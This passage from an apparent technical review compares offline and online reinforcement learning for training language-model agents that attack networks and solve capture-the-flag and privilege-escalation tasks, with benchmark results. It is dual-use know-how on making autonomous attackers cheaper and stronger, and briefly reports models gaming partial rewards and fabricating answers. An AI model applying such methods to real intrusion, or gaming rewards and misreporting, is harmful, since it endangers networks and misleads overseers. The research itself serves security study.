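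Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the recordings contain every action in every recorded situation, which will rarely be true of attack recordings. In experiments on simulated control tasks and games, the method often earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods.

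Caution also has a drawback, since it penalises good actions missing from the recordings along with bad ones. *Conservative Q-learning* can also suffer from poor data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method's performance on two simulated walking and running tasks fell as the share of random play in the recordings rose.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine proposed implicit Q-learning in 2021. It avoids estimating the values of untried actions during training. It learns a second quantity, $V(s)$, which stands for the value of a situation when the agent acts about as well as the better recorded agents did:

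$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is 0.5, $V(s)$ is the average value of the actions recorded in that situation. If $\tau$ is 0.9, the loss weights errors that set $V(s)$ too low nine times as heavily as errors that set it too high, so $V(s)$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action. On Share, where the two recorded actions are worth 96 and 98, the average is 97, but $\tau=0.9$ gives 97.8. The method uses $V(s')$ in place of the maximum in the Q-learning update. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value exceeds $V(s)$.

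The Decision Transformer has no value estimates to inflate. It is a sequence model, like a language model, and learns to predict the next recorded action from the history and the reward that was still to come:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k,\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\mid \hat R_1,s_1,a_1,\dots,\hat R_t,s_t\big)$$

$\hat R_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the recording. When the model is used, the user asks for a high total at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it comes in (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *Real-time Network Intrusion Detection via Decision Transformers*). Failed attempts are useful here because they teach the model what low-reward behaviour looks like.

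It is less clear that this method can stitch. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), a paper on mobile-phone networks, credits the Decision Transformer with joining parts of mediocre trajectories into an optimal one. But on the office network, the data would give it little help. With B known on Desk, the first recording has two actions: trying B, with −3 points still to come, and looking around again, with −1. A request for 97 points is far from both but closer to looking around again, which achieves nothing. The training objective does not carry the success in the second recording back to Desk, so any stitching has to come from the model's ability to generalise. Chen and colleagues themselves cite research showing that the method depends on how good the recorded behaviour was.

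### When offline learning should beat cloning

Cloning is simpler than any of these methods, so a developer needs a reason to do more. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derive limits on how far each approach can fall short of the best policy when no attempt can earn more than 1 point in total. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are:

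$$\text{cloning: }\;(C^*-1)H+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{offline RL: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|S|$ the number of possible situations, and $H$ the effective length of the task. $C^*$ measures how well the recordings cover the situations the best policy would reach and the actions it would take there. It equals 1 if the best policy produced the recordings and grows as coverage gets worse.

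More data shrinks every term except the first one for cloning. If $C^*$ is 1.02 and $H$ is 20, that term stays at 0.4 however many recordings there are, because a clone keeps copying the recorded agents' mistakes. Offline learning has no term that stays fixed as data grows. If the recordings are perfect, cloning's first term disappears, and cloning does about as well as any offline method can without further assumptions about the environment.

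Offline reinforcement learning has an advantage over cloning under two main conditions. One is a long task with noisy, mediocre data, where it can even beat cloning trained on the same amount of expert data. The other is near-expert data on a task where the reward is sparse, or where only a few situations require the agent to choose exactly as the expert did. Good recordings can also cover the task imperfectly for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, if the agent starts from a different foothold than the recorded expert, $C^*$ rises above 1 even if the expert never made a mistake.

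Network attacks seem to fit these conditions well because they are long, success usually comes once at the end, and recordings contain many detours. But the theory assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the possible situations form a countable list, and neither is true of a language model on an unfamiliar network. Experimental results are also mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which cloning, or cloning only the best attempts, did better than offline learning. They also cite work showing that cloning is preferable when a developer can test only a few candidate policies in the real environment. This qualifies the safety argument for offline methods, because choosing their settings well may require the live trials that offline training avoids.

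### What fine-tuning on recordings has achieved

*Hackphyr* is an early example of an attacker fine-tuned in this way. Rigaki and colleagues wanted a model that a company could run on its own hardware, without sending details of its network to a commercial provider. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,641 questions and answers. Most of these taught it to understand the state of the simulated network and propose valid actions. Only 113 showed it good moves, taken from games GPT-4 had played on the small network. The researchers kept only moves that had led to a new state.

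Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on the small network from 30% to 94%. The researchers also used that network to choose their training settings, so the larger networks are a better test. On the one with an extra layer of servers, which the training data did not include, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. However, every valid action in the simulator succeeded, which made the task easier. When the researchers added an automatic defender that reacted to repeated actions and scans, success fell to 60% on the small network and 23% on the layered one. A simple Q-learning agent that had practised for 50,000 attempts beat *Hackphyr* on the small defended network, with a 78% success rate, but it never succeeded on the layered network, and its network kept the same addresses throughout.

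*Cyber-Zero* and CTF-Dojo applied fine-tuning to capture-the-flag tasks on a larger scale. *Cyber-Zero* started from 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 tasks. One language model played the contestant, and another simulated the computer and could give a hint when the contestant got stuck. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the simulated sessions that ended with the correct flag. CTF-Dojo used real software, and its agents solved 274 of 658 tasks, which yielded the 486 trajectories in the training set.

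Both projects fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, and tested it on the same three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, along with the score of DeepSeek-V3, the model that generated all of the *Cyber-Zero* trajectories and some of those in CTF-Dojo:

| Model | InterCode-CTF (high school, 91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (university, 192 tasks) | Cybench (professional, 40 tasks) | All 323 tasks |
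|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| After *Cyber-Zero* | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |

The overall gain was 11.4 percentage points for Cyber-Zero and 9.9 for CTF-Dojo. The conference abstract by Zhuo and colleagues gives CTF-Dojo's largest gain as 11.6 points, but the detailed scores support 9.9. About half of the additional tasks solved with CTF-Dojo were high-school tasks.

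Surprisingly, recordings of sessions that never took place worked slightly better than verified ones. But *Cyber-Zero* had about nineteen times as many trajectories, so each CTF-Dojo trajectory helped far more on average. The two datasets also cover different tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much the real software contributed. Training on a wider variety of tasks clearly helped. When Zhuo and colleagues used only a tenth of the *Cyber-Zero* tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on the high-school benchmark, slightly below its 60.4% before training. With all the tasks, it scored 73.6%. More attempts at the same tasks also helped. Going from one trajectory per write-up to three raised that model's score on the university benchmark from 5.7% to 9.9%.

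All these scores date from 2025 and no longer indicate what the best agents can do. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 86.8% of the high-school tasks, which left little room for improvement. Models that can break into AISI's hardest test network unaided would probably do far better on all three benchmarks than any model in the table. The results are still useful evidence about the method because they compare the same model before and after training. They show that training on a few hundred recordings can make a mid-sized open model much better at these tasks, but not that the trained model comes close to today's strongest attackers.

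### How much of this is offline reinforcement learning?

All three projects fine-tuned a model on selected examples. None used offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because no value estimate or reward-to-go entered the training. *Pentest-R1* calls its first stage offline reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on how well the model's output matches the expert's recorded step, so that stage is close to imitation. Attack agents trained with conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning or a Decision Transformer are hard to find.

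*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Wei, Bierbrauer and colleagues, 2024) is one of a few examples in defence. It simulates a military network on which a coerced employee tries to smuggle data out of a database. The defender can do nothing, change a user's password, shut down the database server or consult a human operator. The researchers recorded a defender that chose among these responses at random, counted how often each choice led to each outcome, and calculated the best policy from the counts. Random choices helped because they covered all four responses, so the calculation relied less on guesses about untried ones.

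The calculation took minutes. The resulting defender mostly did better than one that chose actions at random, which is a weak baseline, and it got worse over later rounds as the attacker changed its behaviour. Wei and colleagues conclude that such an agent needs regular retraining. The policy was a short, readable table. One of its rules was to shut down the database server whenever somebody ran a disk check, which the attacker did in the recordings but administrators also do. A security team could find and remove that rule before using the policy.

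Other projects apply offline methods to intrusion detection. Chen and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer that reads network traffic packet by packet and decides whether to flag it as malicious, pass it as harmless or wait for more packets. It was more accurate and faster than several alternatives on public datasets. But flagging a packet in a recording does not change the packets that follow, so the task is closer to classification than to planning an attack or a defence. Chen and colleagues say that offline reinforcement learning had rarely been used for intrusion detection before their work.

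Piplai, Joshi and Finin (2023), in *Offline RL+CKG*, used conservative Q-learning to detect malicious processes in recordings of 25 malware samples. They argue that the method is too cautious because new malware variants fall outside the data by definition. When they used outside knowledge about each malware family to raise the values of some unseen combinations, detection improved for three of the four families but got slightly worse for a single model trained on all of them. With so few samples, these results only weakly suggest that the method's penalty on unseen combinations might be a handicap in security.

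The theoretical case for offline reinforcement learning is therefore much stronger than the practical evidence for it in this field. Most of the practical evidence for learning from recordings supports filtered imitation instead.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student that imitates only its teacher's successful attempts may learn to solve a task more reliably than the teacher does. Suppose a teacher solves a task in 20% of attempts. In six independent attempts, it has a 74% chance of solving the task at least once, and the student sees only the successes. A common objection to imitation is that the student can at best equal its teacher. This is roughly true if the student copies everything the teacher does, but the projects above copied only a selection.

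In CTF-Dojo, the two teachers also had write-ups to help them. These raised the share of tasks solved from 30.4% to 33.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 23.9% to 32.5% for Qwen3-Coder. The student therefore learned from successes that the teachers might not have achieved alone. Zhuo and colleagues also report that using several teachers improved the student, which makes sense if each solves tasks that the others cannot.

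The benchmark scores are consistent with this. Of the 323 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved about 98, the student trained on CTF-Dojo about 103 and the one trained on *Cyber-Zero* about 108. These leads of five and ten tasks are small and could be partly luck. The clearest advantage was on the university tasks, where the *Cyber-Zero* student solved 26 and its teacher 12. On the professional tasks, the teacher solved 11 and each student solved 7. *Hackphyr* did not beat GPT-4 on any of the three networks, with or without a defender, but it was a small model trained on only 113 of GPT-4's moves.

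So a student can surpass its teacher's usual performance, at least on some kinds of task. Learning something that no teacher ever managed, even by luck or with a hint, is harder. In CTF-Dojo, 384 of the 658 tasks had no successful attempts, so filtered imitation could learn nothing from them.

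## The case for learning by acting

An agent that keeps practising might solve some of the CTF-Dojo tasks that no recorded agent solved, because it can try actions that aren't in the recordings. This possibility is the strongest argument for online reinforcement learning. By practising, the agent also sees the results of its own mistakes.

On the office network, an expert who already knows that login B works records no failed logins. If an agent trained to imitate that expert tries login A, it gets an error message that was not in its training data. An agent that learns from scratch by acting gets that error often and learns that trying B next leads to a reward. Acting also corrects offline learners' tendency to overestimate the value of some actions, because the agent tries the overrated action and it fails.

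### How small errors add up

Suppose a clone chooses a wrong action 2% of the time in the situations its expert visited. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without an error is $0.98^{20}\approx0.67$ over 20 steps and $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$ over 50. An agent can make a mistake and still reach the goal, but a wrong action can also lead to a situation the expert never visited, where the 2% figure no longer applies. The clone may then keep making errors until the attempt ends, which is the problem *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) addresses.

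Two bounds express the difference between a learner that cannot recover and one that can:

$$\text{cost}(\hat\pi)\le\text{cost}(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon\qquad\qquad\text{cost}(\hat\pi)\le\text{cost}(\pi^*)+u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $T$ is the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the left-hand bound, $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters. The bound contains $T^2$ because it multiplies the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of steps that remain after it, and both grow with the length of the task. If every step after the first mistake is wrong, the clone in the example wastes an average of 3.7 steps out of 20 but 18.8 out of 50, about five times as many in an attempt two and a half times as long.

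In the right-hand bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over from there. On the office network, a failed login normally wastes one step, so $u$ is about 1 and the expected loss over 50 steps is at most about one step. But if Share locks the account after a single failure, even an expert cannot recover, so $u$ is close to the number of steps remaining and the advantage disappears. Learning to recover therefore helps most on networks where a mistake wastes only a few steps.

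*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, a method for achieving a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, an expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those situations, and the next round of training uses all the answers collected so far. This requires an expert who can respond to any situation. Old recordings cannot provide those answers, but reinforcement learning does not require them, only a reward.

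The problem also affects language models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) converted the attempts of student and expert models into lists of numbers and found that the two differed more as an attempt went on. For example, a student that looks for a bug in the wrong file soon faces a situation that the expert's recordings do not contain.

### When cloning avoids the problem

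For more than a decade, the squared bound was a standard reason to distrust cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the reason is weaker than it looked. The older analysis counts wrong actions one at a time. In practice, cloning usually minimises the log loss, the same quantity that SFT reduces, which measures how improbable the model finds the recorded actions. For this kind of cloning, they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

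$$\text{reward}(\pi^*)-\text{reward}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the most reward an attempt can earn, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent. The task's length, $T$, does not appear directly in the limit. If the only reward is 1 point for success, $R$ is 1 however long the attack takes. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$, and the limit grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

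The proof bounds the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in an attempt. An attempt with a departure loses at most $R$, so errors don't compound across steps. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because that calculation starts from a given error rate per step, while the proof starts from a given number of recordings.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The expert must also be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, the error can shrink only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The squared dependence on length can also return when every step earns reward.

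Attack recordings often break these conditions. A policy that works from observations alone cannot reproduce a sampler that reads the map, or an agent whose hints were later deleted. A dataset that pools recordings from several language models is far from deterministic. A cloned policy may also fall further short of the expert on deeper networks. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the clone's shortfall did not grow with task length on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated expert. Breaking into a deeper network is probably more like the bracket task than like walking further.

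Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which learning by interaction is still better. In one, the learner could discover the right policy at once by visiting a situation that the expert never visits. A similar case in an attack would be a file on Desk that states which login is current. An expert who already knows the login has no reason to open the file, so no recording includes it, but a learner that explores finds it quickly. Foster and colleagues call such examples somewhat contrived, but finding out what experts already know is a large part of breaking into an unfamiliar network.

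Both sides of this debate are about imitation, which aims to match an expert. The proof weakens the claim that clones must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't affect the argument from discovery, because an agent that matched the expert perfectly would still be unable to solve the tasks the expert failed.

### Learning from scored attempts

Most online training of language models uses a policy gradient. The agent makes an attempt, the verifier scores it, and training makes the actions in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely:

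$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward and $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters. Changing $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ makes action $a_t$ more likely after history $h_t$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the attempt went than expected. Cloning uses the same update, except that somebody else chose the actions and $A$ is always 1.

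The agent needs an estimate of the reward to expect. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that network is typically as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, replaces the second network with the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75, and each of the three failures gets −0.25.

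GRPO usually then divides these numbers by their standard deviation, though researchers disagree about whether it should. The division raises a successful attempt's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65 when one attempt in eight succeeds, but only from 0.5 to 1 when four do. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing favours tasks where nearly all attempts end the same way, but not dividing reduces the weight of a rare success on a hard task, which may be the most useful attempt.

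In either version, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual training charts can look healthy while this is happening. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect more favorably, as a natural curriculum, because the model learns only from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

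### Why practice usually needs a head start

Suppose an attack requires ten correct decisions in a row, and an untrained model gets each one right half the time. The model succeeds in about one attempt in a thousand. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, only about one group in 128 contains a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Suppose that fine-tuning on recordings raises the chance of each correct decision to 80%. The success rate rises to 11%, and about 60% of groups contain a success.

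Improvements multiply over a long task just as errors do, so a mediocre clone can be a very good starting point for practice. Recordings and practice are therefore complementary more often than the debate suggests, because recordings bring the success rate above zero and practice can then raise it.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse when more of their training problems produced no successes, with a correlation of −0.86. This fits the argument but does not prove it, because weaker models will fail every attempt at more problems anyway.

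Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can narrow the range of things it tries, which leaves less to discover. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) therefore gives the model the opening part of a recorded solution and lets it finish. For unscaled advantages, the learning signal is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it peaks at 50% and is about 25 times weaker at 1%. Beliaev's method adjusts the opening's length during training to keep the average success rate near 50%, then withdraws it so that the model ends up working unaided. Compared with ordinary GRPO using the same training computation, apart from a one-off calibration, a very small model solved 2.1 times as many hard mathematics problems, and a model almost three times its size solved 1.6 times as many.

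The equivalent on the office network would be to start the agent on Share, one login away from Vault, and move the starting point back to Desk once the agent succeeds regularly. This works only if somebody can put the network into that halfway state on demand.

Not every agent needs help. On *Hackphyr*'s small network, even random play succeeded often enough to give a learner plenty to work with.

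### Practice on generated puzzles

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) ran a small experiment that shows both the promise and the limits of practice. They wrote a program to generate 50 types of capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the solver must recover a hidden string from badly encrypted text. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and set aside another 50, checked by hand, for testing. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, which could write and run short programs as it worked on the puzzles.

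Before training, the model solved 10% of the test puzzles in at least one of eight tries. Afterwards it solved 88%, or 90% if it had received hints during training. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the 10% covers puzzles of every difficulty, while the paper describes the later scores as results on easy ones. The paper's introduction gives the starting point as 35%. If that is the untrained model's score on the same easy puzzles, the gain without hints is 53 percentage points rather than 78, which is still large.

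Some of the improvement came from correcting one of the model's own mistakes. Early in training, it often wrote a program that would have found the answer, then gave a made-up answer before the program had run. A recording of a competent agent would not show this habit or its consequences. During training, the habit caused attempts to fail, and the researchers added a penalty for it. The model learned the required answer format within about 50 rounds of training, while the share of attempts that solved the puzzle rose slowly throughout, from 10% to 30%.

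Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy puzzles, because hard ones made the training go wrong. The model also received partial rewards for correct formatting, valid tool calls and programs that ran without errors, together worth four-fifths as much as a correct answer. When no attempt in a group solved the puzzle, only the partial rewards differed between attempts, so the model learned to earn those rewards without solving the puzzle.

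The gains carried over weakly to other tests. On 120 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for students, the version trained with hints solved 18%, a gain of 11 percentage points, and the version trained without them gained 1 point. But 95 of those tasks came with files that the agent could not handle well. On a multiple-choice cryptography test, the model trained first with hints and then without them rose by 15 points to 19%, and the other two barely changed. Eight independent random guesses at a question with eight options would include the right answer about two-thirds of the time, so the scores on this test probably reflect trouble giving an acceptable answer more than knowledge of cryptography.

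On the generated puzzles, the model trained with hints solved 14% of the puzzles in at least five of its eight tries, compared with 24% for the model trained without them. Hints during training seem to have expanded what the model could occasionally do, but left it less reliable than the model trained without them.

### Simple rewards for a defender

Designers of simulated networks usually give defenders detailed rewards that penalize each compromised machine and often each action. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether this detail helps. They trained defenders with five reward functions in two simulators. One models a simple line of 2 to 50 machines, and the other, MiniCAGE, models a company network of 13 machines in three zones. They repeated each training run 25 times and tested every resulting policy over 1,000 attempts of 100 steps.

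Agents trained on different rewards are hard to compare, since each has its own scale. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised machines, taking the highest number reached at any moment within a step. The usual practice is to look only at the end of the step, which misses a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores in between. In the table, lower is better, and the figures for the line of machines come from defenders that could also place decoys:

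| Reward | Line, average of all sizes | Line, 50 machines | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 9.75 | 1.29 |
| The same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 6.58 | 1.35 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 26.76 | 2.77 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 17.78 | not tested |
| Detailed penalties | 6.21 | 16.06 | 1.41 |

The worst outcome is the loss of every machine on the line, or disruption of the main operational server in MiniCAGE. On the line, the two rewards for keeping the network clean far outperformed the others. When the attacker always moved first on the 50-machine line, all 25 runs with either of these rewards found the best possible policy, and none of the runs with detailed penalties did. Punishing only the worst outcome worked very poorly, because once the defender learns to avoid that outcome, it receives no further signal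 to learn from.

A penalty per compromised machine did surprisingly poorly, given that it nearly matches what the researchers measured. The size of the reward values may be part of the reason. Bates and colleagues also found that adding a constant to every reward had a significant effect on learning with PPO, even though it does not change which policy is best, and they did not tune the training settings for each reward. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against common practice, but weaker evidence that detail in a reward is itself harmful.

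The MiniCAGE results are much less clear-cut. Average losses differ by about a tenth of a machine, but in the worst 5% of cases the defender trained with the simplest reward lost 3.11 machines, compared with 2.02 for the one trained with detailed penalties. Attackers facing the simple-reward defender disrupted the operational server more often (0.28 times per attempt, compared with 0.03) but gained high-level access to office servers far less often (1.3 times per attempt, compared with 21.8). The simple reward does better if all machines count equally, but an organisation that cares mainly about the operational server might prefer the detailed penalties.

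An attacker cannot expect the same benefit. Bates and colleagues explain that simple rewards work partly because the defender starts each attempt at or near its goal, with a clean network. It earns points immediately and learns by losing them. An attacker starts at its farthest point from the goal, so rewarding only success brings back the problem of groups in which every attempt fails.

### What practice costs

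The most obvious drawback of learning by acting is the time it takes. On the 50-machine line, each defender trained for 2.5 million steps. At five seconds a step, the pace of Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network, a single run would take 145 days. Even in simulators, Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor days for all their experiments. Training can also slow down as the agent improves. They cite work on finding flaws in web applications, in which a better attacker crashes its target more often and spends more of its time waiting for it to restart.

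Many attempts are wasted. A common remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt had the same result, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the attempts have already run by then. Practice can also break things. One program that Muzsai and colleagues' model wrote tried to list so many possibilities that it ran out of memory and crashed its container.

A learner that acts can also exploit a faulty reward. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies. The scorer was biased towards long replies, and the replies grew longer. Training on chat alone improved the model's chat performance but lowered its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems, which the reward did not cover, from 47.4% to 35.0%.

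Practice also fits the policy to the training environment's simplifications. On the line of machines, the attacker always enters at the same place. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on either reward for a clean network restored a machine at all 100 steps, presumably always the entry machine. This is the best possible policy in that simulator, but in an office it would mean wiping somebody's computer 100 times in a row. The fixed turn order also makes the task easier. When the order was random, the attacker could sometimes act twice before the defender responded, and the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 4.5 even with the best reward, although the defenders had trained under the same conditions.

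### Between offline and online

An online learner usually trains on attempts made by a slightly earlier version of its policy, because the policy may change while a batch of attempts is running. PPO allows for this by reweighting actions. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to take an action as the version that made the attempt, the action counts 1.5 times as much, up to a cap. The practical question is how old the attempts can be before they stop being useful.

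Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by varying one setting, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the attempts. Refreshing after every update makes the training online, and never refreshing makes it offline. For most runs they used direct preference optimization, which takes a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem and makes the correct one relatively more likely. On the 500 mathematics problems, the model scored as follows:

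| How often the generating model was refreshed | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 |
| Every update, with GRPO | 58.1 |

Offline training achieved a little over half of the online gain. Training on attempts up to 100 updates old worked as well as training on fresh ones, within the margin of error, but on chat requests, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable. These tasks also called for single answers, unlike a 50-step attack, where an outdated choice changes everything after it.

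The offline attempts in this experiment came from the model itself, as it was before training. Attack recordings usually come from a person, an algorithm or a different model, which puts them further from anything the policy would do. The age of the data is therefore only one way in which training can fall between the two extremes. Another is who acts, and several methods divide a single attempt between two agents:

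| Method | Who acts in the training data | Interaction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Somebody else | None |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | The current policy, then an expert | Yes, with an expert available |
| Recorded opening | Somebody else, then the current policy | Yes, from a chosen midpoint |
| Slightly old attempts | A recent version of the policy | Yes, in batches |
| Fully online | The current policy | At every update |

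*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses the second of these arrangements, in which the student gets into difficulty through its own actions and the teacher demonstrates how to recover. This provides the examples of recovery that clean recordings lack, without requiring the student to discover them by chance. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) instead mixes stored attempts with new ones, and suggests that stored data will become more valuable as developers accumulate solutions to hard problems across many training runs.

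For an agent that practises on real software, being able to learn from attempts made by earlier versions of itself may matter more than the choice of algorithm. If an attempt takes eight minutes, strict online training leaves the learner idle until the slowest one in the batch has finished. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that such agents could keep updating while long attempts are still under way. If the learner accepts attempts that are a few updates old, its developer can run as many copies of the network as they can afford.

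## Recordings against live practice: what direct comparisons show

Researchers can compare learning from recordings with learning by live practice more reliably if they train copies of one model in different ways and test them all on the same tasks. If they use different models, the results reveal little about the training methods, because the models may have been unequal before training. Two projects have trained and tested copies of one model this way with language models that attack computers, and several more have done so with agents that search, write code or call other software. None of them tried every combination of methods under equal conditions.

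### From 41% to 93%

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters for privilege escalation and called the trained version PrivEsc-LLM. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and has to gain full control of it. A verifier confirms success by checking for a random secret in a file that only the administrator can read.

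The test is an existing benchmark of 12 machines, each with its own weakness. The researchers wrote generators that create practice machines in ten families of weakness. To keep the benchmark's answers out of training, they barred the generators from using its passwords, file names and vulnerable programs. They also searched the recordings for those values and found none. They used a second set of generated machines, with its own passwords and programs, to choose between training methods. In one family, for example, the practice machines used 24 vulnerable programs, the second set used 3 others, and the benchmark used programs found in neither set. The researchers did not use the benchmark to make any decisions about training.

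Ten of the 12 benchmark machines have a weakness from a practised family. One has a weakness that no generator covers, but the untrained model already exploits it every time or nearly every time. The last has a weakness from a family that the researchers deliberately withheld.

Training began with SFT on 2,000 successful recordings, which a larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had made on generated machines. Online reinforcement learning on generated machines followed. In the final test, each model attacked each machine ten times and had 20 rounds per attempt, where a round is one reply from the model and any tool calls in it:

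| Model | Successes in 120 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 40.8% |
| After SFT | 95 | 79.2% |
| After SFT and online practice | 112 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 119 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

SFT looks like the bigger contributor because it added 46 successes, compared with 17 from live practice, but it also came first, when there were more failures to fix. It removed 65% of the untrained model's failures, and practice then removed 68% of those that remained. The trained model costs about 1/83 as much per success as Claude Opus 4.7, which will appeal to criminals as well as testers.

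When Normann and colleagues ran the benchmark again with twice as many attempts, practice still produced a gain of 9 percentage points, down from 14. The gain was 15 and 12.5 points with two other wordings of the instructions. Wording had a much larger effect on the untrained model's success rate than on the gain, with the rate falling from 42% to 22% under the briefest instructions.

No copy of the model learned by practice alone, so the experiment cannot show that the recordings were necessary. At the untrained model's success rate of 41%, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success about 98% of the time, which is plenty for online training. The true figure would be lower because the successes were concentrated on certain machines. The practice stage took about seven times as much computing time as SFT, and nobody tested what training on more recordings for the same computing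 time would have achieved.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

Before the practice stage, Normann and colleagues compared six kinds of recording. In half of them, the teacher had the solution in front of it, and the researchers removed the solution from the data afterwards. In the other half, it saw only what the student would see. They also varied how much of the teacher's reasoning they kept. Each student learned from 2,000 recordings and then made 500 attempts on generated machines outside the training set:

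| Reasoning kept | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Shortened | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The teacher with the solution succeeded more often and wasted fewer steps, so its recordings look like better lessons. But, as with the samplers that read the map, the student cannot see why the teacher did what it did. If $o$ is what the student sees and $s$ is the full truth about the machine, a perfect clone ends up with this policy:

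$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)$$

The clone averages the teacher's behaviour over all the possibilities it can't tell apart. On the office network, where logins A and B are equally likely to be live, a teacher given the solution always picks the right one, and its clone picks each half the time. Guessing does little harm when there are only two logins. But if a machine could have any of ten weaknesses and looks the same at first in every case, the informed teacher goes straight to the right one, and its clone learns to guess among the ten. A teacher without the solution has to investigate first, so its clone learns to investigate too. The recordings fit this explanation, since the uninformed teacher's were about two and a half times as long as the informed teacher's when the full reasoning was kept.

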